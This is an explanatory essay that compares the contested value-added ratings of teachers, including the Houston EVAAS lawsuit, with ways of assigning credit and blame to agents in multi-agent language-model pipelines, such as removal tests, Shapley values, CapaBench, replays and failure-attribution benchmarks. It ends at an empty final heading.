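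The equation also carries the fourth-grade teacher's 2 points forward in full. But teachers' effects on test scores fade by half or more within two years. If only 1 of the 2 points is left by the end of fifth grade, the pupil will score 52.4, and the missing point will count against the fifth-grade teachers. Under this equation, taking over a class from an excellent teacher can therefore lower a teacher's rating.

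Jacobs and Wallach then ask whether the scores pass the usual tests of a measurement. One is reliability, which means that a teacher who hasn't changed should get a similar score the next time. They cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another test is whether the scores agree with other measures of the same thing. For this they cite Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents.

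Both stories come from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and they show that alarming results happen but not how often. Wysocki's case is also harder to interpret than it looks. Jacobs and Wallach themselves say that comparing a score with another measure is only informative if somebody has already validated the other measure, and it isn't clear that principals' opinions have been validated. A study of thirty schools in AERA's file found a positive but weak correlation between value-added scores and principals' informal evaluations, which could mean that the scores are inaccurate, that the evaluations are, or both.

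### Code that passes the tests

For a coding agent, passing a benchmark's tests is also a stand-in for writing code that a project would accept. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified. It hired four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written code changes as they would in normal work, without knowing whether a human or a model had written them. The changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

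Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

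Their reasons ranged from bad style to breaking other code or not fixing the problem. This matters for rating individual models because the reasons varied by model. If every model lost the same share of its passes, the ranking would stay the same. But GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus were almost tied on the tests, with 61 and 60 passes out of 95, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. In a pipeline, a reviewer agent that tidies up code would get no credit for it in the test results, much like the teacher who helps colleagues.

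METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. All the changes also came from one scaffold, and the newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller now.

Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI has warned that this can happen with tests taken from real projects, because they were written to check one particular change. METR found little of this. When its maintainers looked at changes that had failed, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks. Contamination, where a benchmark's tasks appear in a model's training data, is a separate problem. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave this as a reason to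 move to another benchmark.

### The Houston lawsuit

Houston began using EVAAS in teachers' appraisals in the 2011–12 school year. In 2012 it made low value-added data an official reason for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of teachers it rated ineffective. Its board defined "ineffective" by the scores, and the district judged principals partly on whether they met the goal. Of the teachers rated ineffective, 20% left in 2011–12, 24% in 2012–13 and 25% in 2013–14.

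It is less clear how many teachers lost their jobs because of the scores. The education historian Diane Ravitch, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, says in a blog post that Houston terminated 221 teachers in one year on this basis (Ravitch 2017). The court describes narrower evidence. The union's president identified twelve members with long-term contracts whom the district had moved to terminate over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or took another post before a hearing. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of others.

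The union and a group of teachers sued in 2014. Researchers from both sides of the academic dispute served as expert witnesses. Rothstein and Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher who had contributed to AERA's statement, testified for the teachers, and Thomas Kane and John Friedman testified for the district. The teachers argued, among other things, that the district violated their right to due process by using scores they couldn't check.

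The judge, Stephen Smith, agreed that they couldn't. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and shared it with neither the teachers nor the district, and the district didn't audit the scores. Rothstein had far more access than any teacher would, and he still couldn't reproduce them. Smith specified that by accuracy he meant only whether SAS had correctly applied its own method to the right data, not whether the method measured good teaching.

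The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a score even if it found a mistake. SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and could change every other teacher's result. Value-added scores are relative, so a teacher needs the data behind all of them to check one. The same is true of AI model ratings fitted to a whole leaderboard at once, although outsiders can at least redo the calculation when the leaderboard is public.

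Smith compared the case to one about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a drug test. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested independently, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith rejected the argument that this reasoning would force SAS to give up its secrets, because a district could let SAS keep them and stop using them to dismiss people.

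Smith threw out the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to effective teaching. He ruled that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", even if they achieve little. The objections about noise and narrow tests therefore failed as legal arguments. The objection about checking survived, but only as far as a possible trial, because Smith was ruling on the district's request to end the case early.

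The case never went to trial. Education Week (2017) reported that it was one of more than a dozen such suits by teachers' unions. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national union AFT, Houston agreed not to terminate teachers over value-added scores that they can't independently test or challenge, and paid $237,000 towards legal costs. It had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016. The settlement doesn't rule out using a published model with shared data, and it doesn't protect teachers from scores that are calculated correctly but are wrong about them.

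### Compared with what?

Hansen and Goldhaber (2015), in *Response to AERA statement on value-added measures*, ask where the warnings about the alternatives are. AERA's preferred alternatives include classroom observation and peer review. Observers see only a few lessons, and a class that is easy to teach can make an ordinary teacher look good. At an American Statistical Association panel discussion (2015), one speaker argued that if evaluations must never make mistakes, schools should give up on evaluation altogether, and that the useful question is how value-added compares with other methods.

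Ratings by people also tend to put nearly everyone near the top. Michigan News Source reports that in 2023–24, the state's school districts rated 43% of teachers highly effective, 56% effective, 1% minimally effective and almost none ineffective. Such ratings avoid harming individual teachers mostly by not distinguishing between them. The maintainers in METR's study were an imperfect standard too, since they rejected almost a third of the changes that the projects had once accepted.

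I find the comparison a convincing answer to the complaint that the scores are noisy, but a weaker answer to the complaint in Houston. Nobody can recompute a principal's opinion either, but a Texas teacher facing termination can cross-examine the principal at a hearing. An observation is also a useful check on a score only if it is independent of that score. The Houston teachers alleged that supervisors had to bring their ratings of classroom practice into line with the value-added scores. The district denied this, and the judge found the facts were in dispute.

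The professional statements don't settle the matter in the critics' favor. The American Statistical Association wrote that it meant neither to promote nor to condemn particular uses. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* objects to opponents who cite the association as calling for the scores to have no role at all. SAS's *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) goes further and claims that EVAAS largely follows the association's recommendations. That claim is hard to reconcile with Houston. The association wanted experts to evaluate a model's assumptions and test how sensitive the scores are to them, which outsiders couldn't do there because the code was secret.

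### What states do now

States have backed away from the scores without abandoning them. The number requiring some measure of pupils' growth in teacher evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 in 2015, then fell to 34 by 2019, according to Education Week (2019). Eight of those 34 did not require the measure to come from the state test. Chalkbeat's *No thanks, Obama* (2019) links the retreat to lawsuits, to parents who kept their children out of the tests (one in five pupils in New York in 2015), and to a 2015 federal law that barred future education secretaries from trying to influence how states evaluate teachers.

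Chalkbeat Chicago's *Illinois poised to end mandate that educator evaluations include student test scores* reports that 30 states still required test scores in teacher evaluations in 2022, while Phi Delta Kappan reports that 27 required or allowed them. Both rely on the National Council on Teacher Quality, so the counts probably differ because their definitions do. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2913*, a January 2026 bill, would remove the growth component wherever a district and its teachers can't agree on whether to include it and no union contract covers it.

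Michigan has reduced the weight of test results in its teacher evaluations, but since 2018 it has funded value-added reports from EVAAS for all its districts. The Michigan Department of Education presents these reports as diagnostic information about pupils' growth in each grade and subject.

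## The case for swapping components and rerunning the pipeline

An engineer who wants to know what a reviewer agent adds to a pipeline can remove it and run the same tasks again. Many engineers therefore see little need for value-added scores. Education researchers adjust for pupils' past results because they have only records of what happened, while engineers can usually run the pipeline again to get the data they lack.

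Running every version of the pipeline on the same tasks removes sorting, and extra runs reduce measurement error. If a company has already sent easy requests to one model and hard ones to another, it can rerun a random sample of those requests on both. Anyone with the same agents and tasks can also repeat the experiment, whereas the Houston teachers couldn't recompute their scores. The engineer still has to choose how to turn the results into a number for each agent.

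### Removing one component

Suppose a pipeline has a planner, a coder and a reviewer. Whenever one of them is out, a weak default takes its place, such as a small, cheap model with the same instructions. With three components there are eight configurations, and these are their pass rates in an invented example:

| Real components (the rest are defaults) | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Planner | 0.30 |
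| Coder | 0.45 |
| Reviewer | 0.20 |
| Planner and coder | 0.65 |
| Planner and reviewer | 0.30 |
| Coder and reviewer | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The simplest test compares the full pipeline with each version that lacks one component. Without the real planner, the pass rate falls from 0.80 to 0.55, so the planner is credited with 0.25. The coder is credited with 0.50 and the reviewer with 0.15. These credits add up to 0.90, but the three components together raised the pass rate by only 0.60. A good plan helps more when the coder is also good, and the test counts that extra gain for both the planner and the coder.

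When agents duplicate each other's work, the test instead gives them too little credit. Jiang and colleagues describe three agents that all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so each gets zero.

### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around both problems in 1953. Applied to a pipeline, his method starts with all defaults, adds the real components one at a time, and credits each with the resulting rise in the pass rate. Because the credit depends on the order, the method averages it over every possible order.

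| Order of arrival | Planner | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, reviewer | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Planner, reviewer, coder | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Coder, planner, reviewer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Coder, reviewer, planner | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Reviewer, planner, coder | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Reviewer, coder, planner | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.167** | **0.367** | **0.067** |

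Each row adds up to 0.60, so the averages do too. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For component *i* out of *n*, it is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* plus *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of the other components, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of components in the group, *v* is the pass rate, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three components, that share is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single component and 1/3 for the pair. The reviewer therefore gets 0/3 + 0.10/6 + 0/6 + 0.15/3 = 0.067.

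*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists the four properties that single out this rule:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the whole gain.
- **Symmetry:** components that make the same difference in every configuration get the same credit.
- **Null player:** a component that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the result is the sum of two scores, the credit is the sum of the credits for each.

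No other rule has all four properties, and the example shows why. The 0.60 gain splits into pieces, each of which appears only when certain components are present. The planner alone adds 0.10 and the coder alone adds 0.25. The planner and coder together add another 0.10, the coder and reviewer another 0.10, and all three another 0.05. The planner makes no difference to the piece that needs the coder and reviewer, so it gets no share of that piece. The other two are interchangeable, so they get 0.05 each. Every piece has only one permitted split, and additivity means that the final credits are the sums of the shares. The reviewer gets 0.05 from the coder-reviewer piece and a third of the 0.05 piece that needs all three, which again totals 0.067.

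The same pieces explain why the removal test came to 0.90. It gives the whole of each shared piece to everyone who shares it.

### Which number to use

The Shapley value divides credit more fairly than the removal test, but it is often the wrong number for a decision. An engineer deciding whether to keep the reviewer needs to know how much this pipeline loses without it, which is 0.15. The reviewer's Shapley value is lower, at 0.067, because it also counts configurations nobody would use, such as the reviewer checking the weak coder's work.

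The difference matters most when the reviewer's cost is counted. *Dynamic Coalition Formation* subtracts an agent's running cost from its credit. If the reviewer's cost is worth 8 points of pass rate, its net Shapley value is about −1 point. Dropping it would still be a mistake, because the pipeline would lose 15 points to save the equivalent of 8. The Shapley value is better suited to another use the paper proposes, pricing contributions when a pipeline's agents belong to different companies.

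With 100 independent runs of each configuration, or 800 in total, the standard error of the reviewer's Shapley value is about 0.032. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.13, so the experiment barely shows that the reviewer is better than its default. Halving the error would take 3,200 runs. Someone who only wants to know whether to keep the reviewer could split the 800 runs between the two relevant configurations, which gives about the same standard error, 0.031, on a larger difference, 0.15. Using the same tasks in every configuration would usually reduce the error further, because a task that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others and the difficulty cancels out.

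### CapaBench

The best-known test of Shapley values on language models is CapaBench, a benchmark from Yang, Huang and colleagues' *Who's the MVP?* (2025). It splits an agent into four modules. The planning module breaks the task into steps, the reasoning module works out the next move, the action module carries it out, and the reflection module looks for mistakes. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, runs all four by default. The researchers then replaced the modules with another model in all 16 combinations, and repeated this for nine test models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark has more than 1,500 tasks, covering online shopping, travel planning, ticket ordering, maths, formal proofs, operating-system commands and robot cooperation.

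The values show which part of the agent benefits most from a better model. With Claude, the maths score rose from 18% to 83%, and the action module accounted for 44 of those 65 points. On operating-system tasks, reasoning accounted for 46 of 60 points. Reflection added at most 7 points for any model. Yang, Huang and colleagues suggest that models often can't find their own mistakes without outside help.

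They also used the values to predict good combinations, by giving each module to a model with a high Shapley value for it. This is how the combinations did against the best single model on each kind of task:

| Task | Best single model (%) | Combination chosen by Shapley values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 37.5 | 43.3 |
| Travel planning | 71.9 | 74.4 |
| Ticket ordering | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Maths | 86.6 | 83.8 |
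| Formal proofs | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| Robot cooperation | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Operating system | 60.8 | 60.8 |

Combining high-value modules won on four kinds of task, tied on two and lost on maths, a more mixed result than the paper's claim that such combinations consistently improve performance. In robot cooperation, Claude had the highest value for every module, so the best combination was Claude alone. The 5.8-point gain in shopping comes from 110 tasks, and its standard error could be as large as 6.6 points if the runs were independent.

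In maths, the four highest module values belonged to four different models. But the researchers had tested each model's modules only with that model's other modules or with Llama's, so the values couldn't show how well four different strong models would work together. Claude's algebra results show how much partners matter. Giving Claude only the planning module lowered the pass rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, while giving it planning and action raised it to 63.2%. One fixed number per module can't fully express this effect, which is the main argument for rating only the whole system.

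### The number of configurations

Each added component doubles the number of configurations, so three components have 8, seven have 128 and ten have 1,024. One run of the Anthropic pipeline that built a music program cost $124, so 100 runs of every configuration of its three agents would cost about $99,000. With ten agents at the same price per run, it would cost about $12.7 million.

One way to save money is to skip configurations that can't work. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *HiveMind* for a stock-trading system with three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into a market outlook, and a trader. A full calculation would need 128 configurations and 448 calls to the language model. The system can't trade without the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent, which leaves 7 × 7 = 49 configurations. *HiveMind* also reuses outputs. For example, an analyst's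 report doesn't depend on the other agents, so it needs to be written only once. Together, these steps reduced the total to 73 calls. Reusing outputs works only if an agent always gives the same output for the same input and information flows in one direction. A coder and reviewer that send work back and forth would break the second condition.

Another option is to test a random sample of configurations, as *MACIE* (2025) does, but sampling adds error. The cheapest option is to return to removing one component at a time. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared this with the Shapley value on four benchmarks and four ways of organising a team, with every agent running GPT-5.4. One of the benchmarks used a pipeline with a planner, coder, tester and reviewer. The two methods ranked the agents fairly similarly, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, and removing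 one agent at a time used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for).

The agreement was strongest in teams where one agent was essential, such as the only agent allowed to edit the code. It was much weaker, at 0.10 to 0.50, on WorkBench, a set of office tasks, where two agents had identical roles and removing either one changed little.

Removal tests also led to a change that helped on new tasks. Lu and colleagues ranked the WorkBench agents on 100 tasks and then removed the one that seemed to do the most harm. On 200 other tasks, success rose by 3.5 percentage points and token use fell by 26.5%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder research benchmark, however, removing even one agent made results worse.

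### What replaces the missing agent

A pass rate "without the planner" is undefined until someone decides what the coder receives instead of a plan. In the example above, the planner's removal score was 0.25 because the default planner was weak. If the default were last year's planner, and the pipeline passed 75% of tasks with it, the score would be 0.05. Both scores are correct, but the second compares the planner with the one the team would actually go back to. Teachers' scores also depend on the comparison used.

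Yang, Huang and colleagues tested how much the default model matters by rerunning the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default instead of Llama and counting how often pairs of test models kept the same order. The order held for 92% of pairs for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection. Chance would give about 50%, so the ranking for reflection depended almost entirely on the default. Rankings were most stable for the modules that contributed most, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone using the values to find an agent's most important part.

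Removing an agent causes more trouble than replacing it with a weaker one, because the other agents then get inputs they don't normally receive. A coder whose instructions tell it to follow the plan may fail because there is no plan, even if it could have solved the task with different instructions. The planner then gets credit for a drop in performance that came from the coder's instructions. Some agents can't be removed because the system won't run without them, such as the orchestrator that many teams use to hand out the work and write the final answer.

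Xia and colleagues score configurations that can't run as zero so that the calculation can continue. Lu and colleagues point out that this may mix up an agent's skill at the task with its role in keeping the system running. A mediocre orchestrator would get a high score simply for being there. In Lu and colleagues' tests on PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting puzzles, removing agents from systems with an orchestrator concentrated the credit on a few agents. Keeping every role and changing only the model behind it spread the credit much more evenly. On a scale from 0 (one agent gets all the credit) to 1 (all get the same), evenness rose from 0.58 to 0.93.

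The replacement can also outperform the original. Lu and colleagues swapped GPT-5.4 for an open model from the same company, GPT-OSS-120B, in one to three of the WorkBench agents. Success rose by 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although token use rose by 19% to 73%. An evaluator who had labelled the open model a weak default would have misread the result.

The best default is probably whatever the team would really do instead. Lu and colleagues have some direct evidence for this from comparing two ways to choose which agent's prompt to improve. Choosing by Shapley values from removal, as Xia and colleagues do, led to an average success rate of 44.2% after improving one agent. Trying an improved prompt on each agent in turn led to 48.0% and used 12% fewer tokens. Removal can give a high value to an agent that is essential but has little room for improvement.

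The result also depends on what the test measures, and rerunning the pipeline doesn't change that. Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind each agent in a medical team and scored the team on both diagnosis and ethical reasoning. The ranking of the agents almost reversed between the two scores. Changing the specialist's model made diagnoses slightly worse but improved ethics scores. A developer who looked only at diagnosis would have kept the model with the lower ethics score.

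### Replaying part of a run

Some researchers replay a recorded run up to a chosen point and change only what follows. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose this for computing Shapley values. They would keep the record up to the missing agent's first turn, then let the remaining agents write new messages while the missing agent does nothing or a fixed reference model takes its turns. This way, luck before that point can't affect the comparison. They haven't tested the method in experiments.

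*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a way to swap single actions. It restores the exact state of a failed run just before one action, swaps in a different action, and has the same agent continue from there five times. It also replays the original action five times as a placebo, because a run that failed once might succeed on a second try anyway. If 3 of 5 runs succeed with the new action and 2 of 5 with the old one, the new action gets credit for only 20 percentage points, which could easily be luck with so few runs.

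Replays are possible only when the software can return to an earlier state. A coding agent's files are easy to restore, but an agent that has emailed a customer can't take the email back.

### Credit from one recorded run

Because reruns are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to assign credit without them. Lu and colleagues tested one alternative, having a language model predict what would have happened without each agent, against real reruns on PlanCraft. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the real run failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

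Jiang and colleagues propose a more careful method that uses one recorded run. It needs a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, each worth some points. For each item that the final answer satisfies, a language model reads the record backwards to trace which earlier statements the item came from and which agent wrote each one. The method uses this trace to work out which groups of agents were enough to produce the item, then calculates Shapley values from those groups.

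In one of their medical examples, a diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agent A extracted the symptoms and agent B inferred the diagnosis from them, but agent C reached the same diagnosis directly from the patient's notes. Either A and B together or C alone would have been enough. If the three agents join in random order, C completes the diagnosis in four of the six possible orders, and A and B in one each, so C gets 6.67 points and A and B get 1.67 each.

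On 50 medical questions that three agents answered separately, the method needed about 14 model calls per question, against 96 for the exact Shapley value. Its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact ranking, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time and 0.48 for asking a language model to divide the credit. The researchers also checked the traced links in other workflows by deleting the statements a link pointed to and running the agent again. The later statement appeared in 96% of replays before the deletion and 2% after it.

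The 50 questions were an easy case, though. Jiang and colleagues' proof that their method matches the ordinary Shapley value assumes that the result depends only on which agents take part, that the record shows everything relevant, and that the order of work doesn't matter. They designed the medical test to meet these conditions, but a pipeline in which the coder works from the planner's plan generally doesn't meet them.

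The method mainly gives up information about what the agents would have done differently. If the coder relied on the planner's choice of algorithm, the record shows that the planner supplied it, but not whether the coder would have picked the same algorithm without a plan. A rerun with a default planner would show that. One record also doesn't show how much luck affected the result, so an evaluator would still need several runs to rate an agent rather than just explain one result.

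The credit also depends on which model reads the record. When the researchers changed the model, the rankings of agents stayed similar, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, but the amounts of credit shifted. Rubric items that penalise a bad answer were especially troublesome. In one case, the model credited two agents with avoiding a mistake that every agent had made. The method suits tasks with detailed rubrics much better than code that passes or fails its tests, which gives it only one item to trace.

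Jiang and colleagues also found agents that got little credit but could do a lot of damage. In one workflow, several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their answers. The final agent added almost nothing new, so it got very little credit. But when the researchers deliberately corrupted its work, the whole system's score dropped sharply. A team that used the credit scores to decide which agents to check most carefully would have given the final agent the lowest priority.

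## The case for rating only the whole system

A formatting agent that gets almost no credit for a team's results can still ruin them when it goes wrong. People who would rate only the whole system take this as a sign that separate scores measure the wrong thing. They attribute a result to the specific combination of agents, their instructions and the order in which they pass work along. Because users get the whole combination, they argue, it should get the rating. Schools could do the same by publishing results for each grade instead of for each teacher.

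A rating for the whole pipeline requires no theory of which agent did what, and rankings of whole systems tend to be more reliable than rankings of their parts. A short mathematical argument also supports rating only the whole system, as does evidence that people and models do badly when they try to blame a failure on one agent.

### Two agents that only work together

Suppose one agent can search a company's files but can't write code, and another can write code but can't see the files. On tasks that need both skills, each agent alone passes 0% and the pair passes 100%. No fixed rating for each agent fits all of these results. Ratings of 0 fit each agent alone, but they add up to 0 when the pair passes 100%. Ratings of 50 add up to the right total, but imply that each agent could pass half the tasks alone. Ratings of 100 match the drop in the pass rate when either agent is removed, but they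 add up to 200.

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) study how to train teams of language models when only the team's final output earns a reward. They prove that agents can't have fixed individual ratings if they affect each other's usefulness. They require that in every possible group of agents, the members' ratings add up to what the group achieves. Since a group can have one member, each agent's rating must equal what it achieves alone. Every larger group must then achieve exactly the sum of what its members achieve alone.

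Fixed ratings can add up to every group's result only if no agent ever makes another more or less useful. The converse also holds. If a coder adds the same amount whichever partners are present, that amount must equal what it achieves alone, because removing its partners one at a time never changes its contribution. If this is true of every agent, each group's result is the sum of its members' solo results, and fixed ratings work.

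Individual ratings don't work in the invented pipeline of planner, coder and reviewer, where the three solo gains add up to 0.35 but the full team gains 0.60.

Ben-Gal and Tong's solution is to let an agent's contribution depend on which other agents are already there. They now require that if agents join one at a time, in any order, their contributions add up to what the group achieves. Only one formula meets this requirement. For an agent *i* joining a group *S*, it is

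*contribution of i given S* = *v*(*S* plus *i*) − *v*(*S*)

where *v* is the group's gain over the defaults. To see why, let the members of *S* join first and *i* last. All the contributions must add up to *v*(*S* plus *i*), and all except the last must add up to *v*(*S*), so the last one has to be the difference. For the invented pipeline, this gives:

| Agent | Alone | With planner | With coder | With reviewer | With both others |
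|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.10 | – | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Coder | 0.25 | 0.35 | – | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Reviewer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | – | 0.15 |

An agent has one contribution for each combination of the other agents, so three agents have 12 contributions between them and ten agents have 5,120. To give each agent a single number, a rater has to pick one of its contributions or average them, as the Shapley value does.

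The proof is sound, but it rules out only fixed numbers that are exactly right for every group, and few raters need that precision. If interactions are small, fixed numbers will be nearly right. Ben-Gal and Tong point out that the result doesn't rule out single numbers as training signals, and they use such numbers that way.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The planner's and coder's separate effects predict a pass rate of 0.55 for the two together when added in percentage points, and 0.58 when added on the log-odds scale that Bulut used. The true rate is 0.65, so changing the scale removes some of the interaction, but not most of it. No scale removes the interaction between the file-searcher and the code-writer, because neither adds anything alone on any scale.

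Real agents depend heavily on what others hand them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite a benchmark called ChainSWE, in which agents repair several bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they started from the code that earlier repairs had left. They also cite an experiment in which models pointed out a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user or a tool than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. A reviewer agent may therefore look better or worse depending on how the pipeline presents the coder's work to it.

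### Finding the step that went wrong

It might be easier to assign blame for one failed run than to divide credit across many runs. Researchers use the term failure attribution for identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced this task for teams of language models in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They count a step as decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, they choose the earliest and blame the agent that took it.

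Two invented failures show problems with this definition. In one, the coder gets a date format wrong at step 4 and the reviewer approves the code at step 6. Correcting either step would have made the run succeed, so both are decisive, and the coder gets the blame only because it acted first. In the other, the planner leaves out a feature and the coder separately gets the date format wrong, and the tests check both. Correcting only one of the mistakes still leaves a failed run, so neither step is decisive.

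These failures involve the same interactions as before. In the first, repairing either agent is enough, so the separate gains add up to twice the joint gain. In the second, repairing only the planner or only the coder gains nothing, while repairing both yields the full gain, as with the pair that only works together.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, acknowledge that several pairs of agent and step can meet the definition in one run, and still choose the earliest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If a reviewer's job was to catch a mistake, the run could still recover until the reviewer missed it, so they blame the reviewer. For the run with the wrong date format, the first rule therefore blames the coder and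 the second blames the reviewer. Both rules are reasonable, and knowing more about the run would not settle which to use.

Some failures may not be any agent's fault. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reviews a study of more than 1,600 recorded runs and reports that poor coordination and flawed system design do as much harm as individual models' errors. For example, if a planner and a coder read the same instruction differently, whoever wrote it may be at fault.

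### From Who&When to full records

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. A program had assembled the teams in 126 of these runs, and people had designed the team in the other 58. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and the researchers then asked language models to identify both from the logs. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

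In Liao and colleagues' comparison, random guessing finds the right agent in 29% of the automatic runs and the right step in 19%. For the hand-designed team, whose runs are longer, the rates are 12% and 4%. The models were therefore much better than chance at naming the agent but hardly better at naming the step.

One reason is that the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it received, such as its instructions or the messages it could see. If the coding agent didn't follow the plan, the log doesn't show whether it ever received the plan. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably assign blame from such logs in at least 21% of the Who&When failures.

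The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems, with each agent's inputs, tool use and settings recorded. An investigating agent searched the runs for the cause of each failure. When it saw only outputs, it named the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. With full records, it named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step, to check whether a change would have helped, raised step accuracy to 33% and barely changed agent accuracy.

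Part of the remaining difference comes from mistakes whose effects appear late. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, methods found the decisive step in 8% of the failures where it came in the first third of the run, and in 52% of those where it came in the last third. An early planning mistake may look harmless until something fails twenty steps later, and by then several agents have acted on it.

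### How far experts disagree

Low accuracy could mean that the models are bad at the task, or that the task has no single right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They hired three experts, with five to more than ten years of experience in AI, to review 289 failed runs separately and mark every step they thought had led to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. Two agreed on 27.8%, and only one expert marked the other 56.1%.

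Much of the disagreement came from the experts' different ideas about how the agents should have done the task. In one example, an expert saw a mistake because they expected the agents to search the web first, while another saw none because they thought it was fine to start by writing code. Agents can reach the same answer in many ways, so whether a step counts as a mistake depends on the approach the expert has in mind.

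Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed more. Before they discussed difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But their question was easier, because they looked for one decisive step and had a rule for cases where a reviewer misses a mistake. The experts in the study by In and colleagues could mark as many steps as they liked, and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what a good run looks like. So some of the 56.1% probably reflects how strict each expert was rather than a real dispute about the cause.

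A shared rule for assigning blame improves agreement, but the rule itself determines who gets the blame in some cases. A team that needs to assign blame consistently can adopt one, just as a company might hold whoever signs off on a report responsible for its errors. Such a rule is useful for running a company, but its verdict is little evidence of how good the report's author was.

### Thinking through a repair and running it

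A decisive step is one whose correction would have saved the run, but most methods don't test whether it would have. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a language model reads the log and estimates which correction would have worked. Nobody reruns the system with that correction. The paper also reports that human annotators often agree poorly.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such labels can't separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. If failed runs often contain a long detour, a judge may blame the detour even when the agents would have failed without it. They propose replaying the run with only the suspected mistake changed, much as ReplayRCA does, and checking that the restored run matches the original.

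The check mattered in one test, where the researchers saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and restored it. They used a fixed program instead of a language model so that the agent added no randomness. Copies restored from the same save agreed with each other in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The save had left out the position of the random number generator, so the copies met different tool failures from the original run. Saving that position too removed all the differences.

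The final score was the same in every case, so the mismatch wouldn't have affected a pass rate. It could still mislead someone looking for the exact step where a run went wrong. The researchers haven't measured how much the mismatch matters when a language model makes the decisions.

### Current accuracy

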